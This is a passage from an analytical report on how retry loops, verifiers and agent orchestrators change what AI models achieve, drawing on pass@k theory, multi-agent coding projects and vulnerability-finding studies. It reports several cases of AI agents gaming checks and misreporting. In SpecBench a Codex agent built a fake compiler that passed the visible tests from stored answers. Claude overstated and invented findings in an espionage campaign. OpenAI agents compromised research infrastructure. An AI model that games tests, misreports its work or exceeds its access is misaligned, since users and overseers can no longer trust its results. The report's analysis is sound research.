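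The tail can also be missing. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at data on repeated attempts to make models answer requests they should refuse. Llama 3 8B answered every request within the number of attempts allowed, and the share it had not yet answered fell faster than any power law. By contrast, if some tasks have exactly *p* = 0, as in the mixed set above, the curve levels off below 100%. An evaluator who wants to know what a system could do with 1,000 attempts therefore has to know the shape of the tail, which consists of tasks on which the model almost never succeeds.

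### What sixteen trials cannot reveal

Most evaluators run far fewer than 1,000 attempts. Consider a task with *p* = 0.2%. In 16 trials the model fails every time with probability 97%, which makes the task look just like one with *p* = 0. But 1,000 attempts would solve it 86% of the time. (Zero successes do put an upper bound on *p*, though a loose one.)

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing more tasks cannot, in general, show how a model would perform with more attempts than the tester ran on each task. A tester who runs *n* trials per task and pools the counts can estimate pass@*k* for any *k* up to *n*. For any larger *k*, there are always two distributions of task difficulty that would produce exactly the same counts, however many tasks the tester adds, but different values of pass@*k*. Singh and Singh construct two that agree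 completely at 64 trials per task and can be separated only by running more trials on each task. In one, failure eventually falls as a power law, and in the other exponentially.

Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' published records of 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what an evaluator who ran only 16 attempts per problem could have concluded about the failure rate at 1,000. They assumed an unlimited supply of similar tasks, which removed ordinary sampling error. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the 16-attempt results were compatible with failure rates from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of over 2,600. The rate in the full records was 3.1%. On CodeContests the range was proportionally much narrower, from 50% to 78%, because the model had failed 87 of the 140 problems in all 10,000 attempts and most of the remaining failure was already visible after 16. With 64 attempts per problem,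 the MATH range shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

Forecasters can get a single number from 16 trials by assuming a shape for the distribution, as Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasting method does. The assumption may be a good one, but Singh and Singh argue that it does not come from the data, so an evaluator should report the forecast and the full range separately.

### Something has to recognise the success

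All of these figures count a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user also needs the system to pick out that attempt. Some fields have a nearly perfect verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, so the user benefits from each gain from repetition. On MATH, where no such checker was available, Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes, which were taking the most common answer and using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest improvement any selection method made in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

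Majority voting fails when a model gets the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, because more attempts will produce more copies of the wrong one.

A verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt does better, but its mistakes put a ceiling on the whole system. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the case in which the system submits a random choice from the attempts that the verifier accepted. Let τ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt gets through with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and an attempt that gets through is correct with probability τ*p*/*s*. So the chance of submitting a correct answer is

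(τ*p*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ]

The bracket approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, but the fraction in front does not depend on *n*. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and one in a hundred wrong ones, which would be respectable for a test suite. With unlimited attempts, a model with *p* = 10% ends up with a correct answer 92% of the time. With *p* = 1% the limit is 50%, and with *p* = 0.1% it is 9%. The limit is lower for weaker models because they produce many more wrong answers for each right one. Rejecting correct answers does less harm, since it mostly just means more attempts. False acceptances also matter little when *n* is small. Over five attempts, this verifier lowers the success rate by at most about five percentage points compared with a perfect one.

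In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the ceiling in practice. They took two sets of short programming tasks that come with a basic test suite and a much more thorough one. They used the basic tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to check whether accepted solutions were correct. One accepted solution, for a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

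Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Some weaker models' solutions were correct less often, even after passing the basic tests, than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No amount of repetition could close that gap, because with this verifier it could only produce more solutions of the same quality.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked when a system should stop retrying. They scored a correct solution as +1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests, and set no penalty for the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. More attempts can do harm even when each is as good as the last, because the easy tasks are solved within a few attempts and the later attempts go to hard tasks, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. The best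 limit varied a good deal between models when the penalty was small, and tasks this short may not represent the work of current agents. The mechanism doesn't depend on either, though, because a retry loop that stops at the first pass accepts any solution that passes, and on a hard enough task that will be a wrong one the tests fail to catch.

### Retrying the step or the whole task

So far each attempt has restarted the whole task. Another option for a long task is to check each step and repeat only the steps that fail. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Three attempts at the whole task raise that to 75%. But if a perfect checker examines every step and the model gets up to three tries at each, a step fails only one time in a million, and the task succeeds 99.99% of the time. The retries add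 about one step on average. Matching that success rate by restarting the whole task would take 21 attempts, or 2,100 steps.

The advantage grows as the model gets weaker:

| Success per step | One attempt at 100 steps | Three attempts at the whole task | Up to three tries at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 75% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.008% | 90.5% |

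A model that errs on one step in ten would need about 38,000 attempts on average to complete a 100-step task if it had to restart after every error. If it can retry just the failed step, it usually finishes on the first attempt because it keeps the steps it has already got right.

The figures in the last column assume that the checker catches every wrong step. If it misses one in ten, the 99% model's success rate drops from 99.99% to about 90%, and the 90% model's drops from 90.5% to about 31%.

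### A million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took step-level repetition about as far as anyone has. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks.

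The system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call received a description of the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. Because the system had no checker with the right answer, it sampled each step repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It completed the puzzle without an error.

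If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against one wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the correct one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues observed an error rate of about one in a thousand steps. At that rate, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes at each step reduces the rate to one error in a billion steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

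With two possible answers, the vote improves accuracy only if *p* is above one half. It can make a fairly reliable model extremely reliable, but a model that is right 40% of the time wins the vote just 23% of the time, so repetition lowers its accuracy. With a verifier, by contrast, one correct sample in a thousand is enough.

The result needed other favourable conditions too. People had already cut the task into steps, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Everything relevant to the next move fitted into a short description of the position, and answers could be compared exactly. Because the solution was known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure each model's error rate beforehand and use it to choose the model and the number of votes. They acknowledge that an ordinary program solves the puzzle easily, and that finding a suitable division into steps is an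 open problem for most work. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER loosely into a general theory of how checks on small pieces stop errors from accumulating. The fit is loose because the theory deals with deterministic checks and MAKER relies on random votes.

Errors also had to be independent enough that votes on the same step did not go wrong together. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never made an error on the same step. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would explain, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Long or malformed answers tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong, so MAKER discarded them and sampled again.

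### Where independence fails

Puzzle moves are uniform and sampling them changes nothing, which is why the arithmetic held up so well. Most tasks are less obliging.

Repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents ran on the same model. One failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%, so the second agent seldom succeeded where the first had failed. Some of the experiment's designs had one agent hand its work to the other, which would itself link their failures. But the link remained strong when the agents worked in parallel on models from different companies. Cuadron and Gupta's ten models also tended to fail on the same chains. All ten failed on the first attempt at 16% of the 280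 chains, whereas independent failures would have produced less than one such chain.

Retrying individual steps has the same problem. Agents in that study completed about 95% of requests given one at a time. With a perfect checker and a second try as likely to succeed as the first, they would complete a chain of 20 requests about 95% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta tested something close to this. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Chain completion rose only from 51% to 59%, because the agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. A model mostly fails requests that it finds hard, so its chance of success on a second try is far below 95%. Agents repaired between a quarter and a half of their mistakes when they were also told which test had failed.

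A verifier can also share the blind spot. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge finished code, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Tests that the agents wrote for themselves did little to reduce the number of undetected mistakes.

Repetition can't help after an error that can't be undone. Evaluators normally avoid this problem by resetting between attempts. In the protocol of *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, every attempt restarts both the environment and the agent's history, so even a disastrous attempt doesn't affect the next one. Outside a benchmark, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and does fatal damage with probability *q*, the system's chance of success is at most *p*/(*p* + *q*), however long it continues. With *p* = 1%, that limit is 50% if *q*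 = 1% and 91% if *q* = 0.1%. The expression resembles the verifier's ceiling because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts also ends the search.

Lesser damage can build up without stopping the loop. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code, and agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. A loop that continues in these conditions may be lowering its *p*.

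The target can change too. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs limits *n* to three, so a thief's chance of guessing the PIN is only three in 10,000. Other targets adapt more gradually. If *p* starts at 1% and halves after every failed attempt because somebody notices and responds, even endless attempts have less than a 2% chance of ever succeeding. Money can also limit the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which covers a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems, sets a default budget of $300 per problem, and the attempts end when it runs out.

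Failed attempts can also make later ones easier. Each session in Huntley's loop leaves its edits and notes in the project's files, so the tenth session may face a smaller problem than the first. In that case the formula for independent attempts underestimates the chance of success, and the extra success comes from the edits and notes carried over between sessions.

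## What do loops and orchestrators achieve in practice?

A loop can take on work far too large for any single session when each session leaves its edits and notes for the next. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a company project that took nearly 2,000 sessions. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a processor can run, and Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

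Carlini's first obstacle was that Claude Code is designed for use with someone at the keyboard. On a long task, it stops partway to ask a question, give a status update or request clarification. Carlini therefore ran it in an endless loop much like Huntley's. The prompt tells the model to break the problem into small pieces, track them, work out what to do next and keep going until the result is perfect. Carlini remarks that Claude has no choice about continuing. One loop did end early because Claude accidentally shut down the program running it.

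Sixteen agents worked at once, each in an isolated environment with its own copy of the code, and no orchestrator assigned the work. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file named after the task into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and removed its claim, and the loop started a fresh session.

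Like Huntley, Carlini kept the project's memory in files, and he told the agents to update their progress notes often. When Claude was stuck on a bug, it often kept a list of failed approaches, the kind of record that Gumaan's results favour.

Over two weeks, the Claude Opus 4.6 sessions cost just under $20,000, or about $10 each, and produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines. The compiler can build Doom and a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

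Carlini didn't have to prompt the agents to continue, but he spent most of his effort improving the tests and other feedback while the loops ran. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that did this. Claude can't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents.

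### One task for sixteen agents

When there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and the agents got stuck. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so running sixteen agents didn't help.

Carlini got the agents unstuck by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the program could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again, which narrowed the search. Different agents could now fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

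The loops kept running throughout the stall, and the agents kept pursuing their goal and fixed the bug they were stuck on. But they had no way to divide the task until Carlini supplied one. His solution needed a finished compiler to compare against, and most people who want a new program have no finished version of it.

Carlini has used the same project to test the Claude 4 series. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real project. He gives no budgets for those attempts, and his harness may have changed between them, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models.

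Opus 4.6 reached a limit too. The loop could have continued indefinitely, but Carlini judged that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities". He tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but new features and fixes often broke working code. One piece of code for starting Linux on ordinary PCs has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. The programs the compiler produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

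### Planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a code editor, also began with agents of equal status that claimed tasks through locks. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a company report from January 2026, that agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and instead rejected any change to the shared file that was based on an outdated version. This was more robust, but the agents began making small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

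Locks were enough to coordinate Carlini's agents, perhaps because the failing tests gave them many separate tasks to claim. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design, which they might not have chosen for themselves.

Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task and keeps at it until it is done, without coordinating with other workers or considering the project as a whole. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. The system can therefore work on a project for weeks, even though each worker pursues only its own task.

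Lin reports that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote a web browser of over a million lines. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that it "kind of works" and reports him saying that nobody intervened during the run. Lin gives no test results for the browser, so its length is better evidence of persistence than of success. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. The result passed the company's early automated checks but still needed careful review.

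Cursor added an agent for quality control and merging, then dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed. Some agents still ran for far too long, and the system needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift.

The choice of model mattered even with a judge to keep the work going. Lin found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 much better at long autonomous work, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts. He thinks the prompts mattered more than either the model or the harness, though he bases this on experience rather than measurement.

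### Passing the tests without doing the task

An endless loop works towards whatever its verifier measures. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this can differ from what the user wants. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, as the specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

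Zhao and colleagues ran each agent inside an outer loop that decided which version of the program to work on next. They tried three of these:

| Outer loop | Version it continues from | Version it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, based on Huntley's loop | The latest | The last |
| Autoresearch | The latest | The one with the best visible score |
| AIDE | The most promising branch of a tree of versions | The one with the best visible score |

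Under all three loops, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings but did much worse on the hidden tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever loop it used. More steps did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. A developer who replaced a strong model with a weak one and a longer loop could therefore see almost the same visible test results but get a worse program.

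In one run on a C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The AIDE loop continued, and the agent later wrote a fake compiler that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, which the agent had obtained by running those programs through GCC. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected it over the real compiler because it had the higher visible score.

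Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that each worked alone but not together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Much of the gap between visible and hidden scores looks more like an ordinary failure to build something difficult, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking, which means pursuing a measure at the expense of its purpose. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but the original tests had not shown that it was needed. Better tests help only if the model can do the work they require, and on the C compiler the same change made the gap 25 points larger.

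Zhao and colleagues also ran their own tests on Carlini's Claude-written compiler, which passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that a C compiler ought to reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Claude's compiler accepted them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the test suite used in development contained only valid programs, so a compiler could pass it without rejecting invalid ones. They describe the development as continuously supervised by humans, whereas Carlini says the agents worked without active intervention, but the gap in the tests is the same either way.

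### A thousand runs to find one bug

Some searches have a much better verifier. If a suspected flaw would corrupt a program's memory, existing software can run the program and check whether the corruption occurs. Anthropic used this kind of check when it searched for unknown flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold that started many separate runs. Each run was directed at a different file, so the scaffold supplied variation as well as repetition.

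About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. At an average of up to $20 a run, $50 would have paid for two or three runs, which would probably have missed the flaw. The $20,000 also paid for the other findings, so not all of it should be counted as the cost of finding this flaw.

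A weaker model can make a thousand runs as easily as a strong one, but a test on the Firefox browser suggests it would achieve much less with them. The models had to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found and Firefox's developers had since fixed. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

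If both models made about the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded roughly 90 times as often, and Opus 4.6 would need about 90 times as many attempts to match it. The difference is smaller for somebody who needs only one success. If "several hundred" means 400, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 0.5% of its attempts and, assuming attempts are independent, would have a 95% chance of at least one success in about 600. A patient user could run that many. But Opus 4.6 may have had a reasonable chance on one or two of the flaws and none on the rest.

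Another Anthropic test suggests that some results were out of reach, or nearly so, for the older models. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst failure each run could cause on a scale of one to five. Mythos Preview reached the top grade on ten targets. Opus 4.6 and an even cheaper model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached grade three once and never went higher in roughly 7,000 runs, though repeated runs on a single target might have done better.

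Repetition might therefore make up for Opus 4.6's lower ability on a few of the Firefox flaws, but the 7,000 single runs give no sign that it would do so for the hardest results.

### The dispute over small models

Stanislav Fort disagrees about how much of the achievement was due to the model. He founded AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that the advantage in this field lies in "the system, not the model". Soon after Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, he gave eight small or inexpensive models the function containing one of the best-known flaws Anthropic had reported, in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted it from a single prompt. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only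 one of the eight worked out the full explanation.

Fort says that these tests do not show that small models can find such flaws from start to finish. He had already isolated the relevant function and explained its context, and choosing where to look is a large part of the work. A critic then pointed out that one of the models still reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired code, and only one was right every time, while three were wrong every time. A program that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on his first test.

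Semgrep, a security company with a stake in the question because it sells code-scanning tools, tried a fairer version of the test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing a flaw, eight times each, and none reliably found either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. The models did much better when given only the flawed function. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 rose from two good answers out of eight to all eight, and the open model Qwen 3.6-plus rose from none to six. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight attempts at the whole file, but each time only after proposing the wrong bug. Even strong models depended heavily on someone narrowing the search, and giving them the right file had already narrowed it considerably.

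In *System Over Model*, Fort responded by removing the hint and having a small model read everything. A simple program ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in that series, over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, prompting it to propose flaws and then review its own proposals over several rounds. Hundreds of proposals survived, and Fort used coding assistants to help examine the 30 or 40 highest-ranked. Some were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All of that weekend's model calls, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

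This is good evidence that a cheap model can find real, unknown bugs without directions, but weaker evidence that it could have found what Mythos Preview found. Fort tested GPT-5.4-nano on the known FreeBSD flaw by running it on the right file, and it succeeded in two of three runs. In a scan of the whole kernel, somebody would still have had to pick that flaw out of hundreds of candidates.

An outside repeat of Fort's method points to the same difficulty. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a personal blog post by someone who sells a course in these techniques, tried two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both seemed to miss the known flaw. But one of them found it in all 17 reruns on the right file, so the original miss was bad luck that a retry loop would have corrected.

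Repetition did not reduce the false alarms. That model's first scan had reported 30 flaws, only one of which was real, and it was not the one clearbluejar was looking for. An extra filtering step, using the same model, cut the 30 to five, which still needed checking by hand. The filter also kept the known flaw when clearbluejar entered it separately. This supports part of Fort's argument, since a better scaffold made an unchanged model considerably more useful, though mostly by rejecting its mistakes.

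In a later online discussion of the post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort himself called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and pointed instead to his company's record. AISLE credits itself and Anthropic with three published FreeBSD flaws each in the same release cycle. But AISLE has used many models, including Anthropic's, so its record may be evidence that a good system matters but cannot establish that a small model is enough.

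Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Some of the rise may come from the extra searching these credits paid for, and earlier models might have done that searching nearly as well.

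The maintainers of curl, a widely used networking tool, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Fort and clearbluejar still needed extra filtering, stronger assistants or a person for those tasks.

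## What do persistent human operators add?

People who work with agents usually do more than type "try again", which a one-line loop could do for them. They also stop for reasons that would not stop a loop.

Human operators mainly supply the goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

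Users also break in while the agent is working. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The last column below is a judgement about what a loop could do in the person's place:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Could a loop do this? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Only if somebody has written the information down |
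| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Partly, with a limit on time or turns |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | No |
| To change the requirements | 5% | No |

The largest group of operator contributions is knowledge from outside the session. The developer of the date program may know, for example, that its odd leap-year rule comes from an old company calendar that isn't documented in any file. Recognising a dead end is harder to classify. A time limit can stop an agent that hangs, but seeing that a busy agent is working on the wrong thing takes some understanding of the project. Carlini saw this when his sixteen agents kept fixing the same bug.

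A bare "keep going" also can't supply the information or access that Claude sometimes stops to ask for. In the cases Anthropic sampled, Claude stopped to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to ask for missing passwords or access 12% of the time. A loop that tells the model to continue without answering its question leaves it to guess what the user wanted or work without the access.

Knowledge and tenacity seem to go together in people. When Anthropic analyzed sessions that hit trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, it found that novices abandoned 19% of them, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Novices reached a success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 4% of troubled sessions, compared with 15% for experts. This is probably because people carry on when they can think of something else to try. But a model rated each user's expertise from the same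 transcript it used to judge the outcome, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

### How much help do OpenAI's agents need?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026), the announcement, reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out those the classifier could not settle.

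Neither the text nor its methods appendix defines "intervention". The word could cover a researcher who typed "continue", one who answered a question, and one who spotted a mistaken assumption and redirected the agent. A loop could have replaced only the first. OpenAI writes that agents need "significant human steering", which sounds like more than restarting them, but the figure can't show whether the humans supplied tenacity or knowledge.

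This measure also can't establish that the help was necessary, because it still counts tasks that the agent would have finished without the researcher. A better measure would compare agents' success on similar tasks with and without a person who is allowed to intervene.

A newer figure comes somewhat closer to this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now complete 46% of 2–4 hour research tasks without human help. That appears to be a share of all such tasks, whereas the September figure was a share of successful tasks in a longer time range, so comparing the two can't show whether the human share is falling. Anthropic did find that interventions per session by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

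People have so far chosen the goals. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents write, and that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human time, so each human decision now leads to much more work than it used to.

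### Why a person stops

A loop stops when it meets a condition somebody wrote, or when something breaks. A person may also stop because they are tired, have scruples or fear being caught.

Fatigue is the easiest of these to remove through engineering. Huntley slept while his loop ran, and a user who checks an agent's work for five minutes every few hours can persist much longer than one who does all the work. A scaffold can therefore add to the operator's tenacity as well as the model's, because each further attempt takes less effort from the person.

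A human operator's scruples can end a project even when it is going well. The evaluator in `/goal` checks whether a condition holds, not whether it is worth reaching. Models can also decline a task, though some users keep pressing them until they comply.

Organisations can also stop, though sometimes only partly. After discovering in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of what Astra had lost went to other models. OpenAI expects this to happen whenever new controls leave valuable computers idle. The restriction held, but the researchers redirected their effort to other work, as a tenacious agent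 does when it meets an obstacle.

### Two intruders with different aims

Fear of being caught matters most when the work is a crime. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

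Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. The attackers' software divided the work into small tasks, passed them to separate runs of the model and tracked progress between sessions. People chose the targets, approved each escalation and made the final decisions about what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and an operator for five to twenty minutes.

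The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The human share may be larger than the estimate. Anthropic based it on the volume and timing of requests to Claude, so it would not include the hours people spent building the software or checking results elsewhere. Share of effort is also a poor measure of importance, since the campaign would have had no targets without those few minutes of human decisions.

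The machine's persistence had a cost for its operators. At its peak the system made several requests a second, faster than any person could, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of discovery, an intruder has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts unnoticed. Somebody who fears prison may stop well before that, whereas a loop takes no account of the risk unless its author included it. (A group with a government behind it may have had less to fear in the first place.)

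A few months later, Amazon investigated an intruder who had much less skill and seems to have had less patience with difficult targets. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who used AI services from at least two companies. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the intruder compromised over 600 network security devices in more than 55 countries. When faced with stronger defences, however, the intruder "moved on to softer targets rather than persisting".

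AWS puts more weight on the intruder's limited skill than on limited persistence. The plans were technically accurate, but the intruder struggled to adapt when conditions differed from them, and a more persistent person with the same skills might only have failed more often. The AI services could have kept producing plans for as long as somebody asked, so a retry loop might have continued where this person stopped, but nobody knows whether the same models would have succeeded.

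Moving on was also sensible for an intruder who wanted money, because any victim would do and further attempts on a hopeless target would have taken effort away from easier ones. The intruder pursued that goal for more than five weeks, changing targets whenever one was blocked. GTG-1002 wanted intelligence from organisations it had selected, so it could not switch targets as easily. Whether dropping a target counts as giving up or only as changing the means depends on how specific the operator's goal is. This matters greatly to the owner of a well-defended network, because an operator who will accept any victim is more likely to leave.

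### Eight weeks of attempts in a laboratory

In hands-on work, persistence may achieve little without knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, but nobody taught them how to do the work. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

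Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With only nine successes, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

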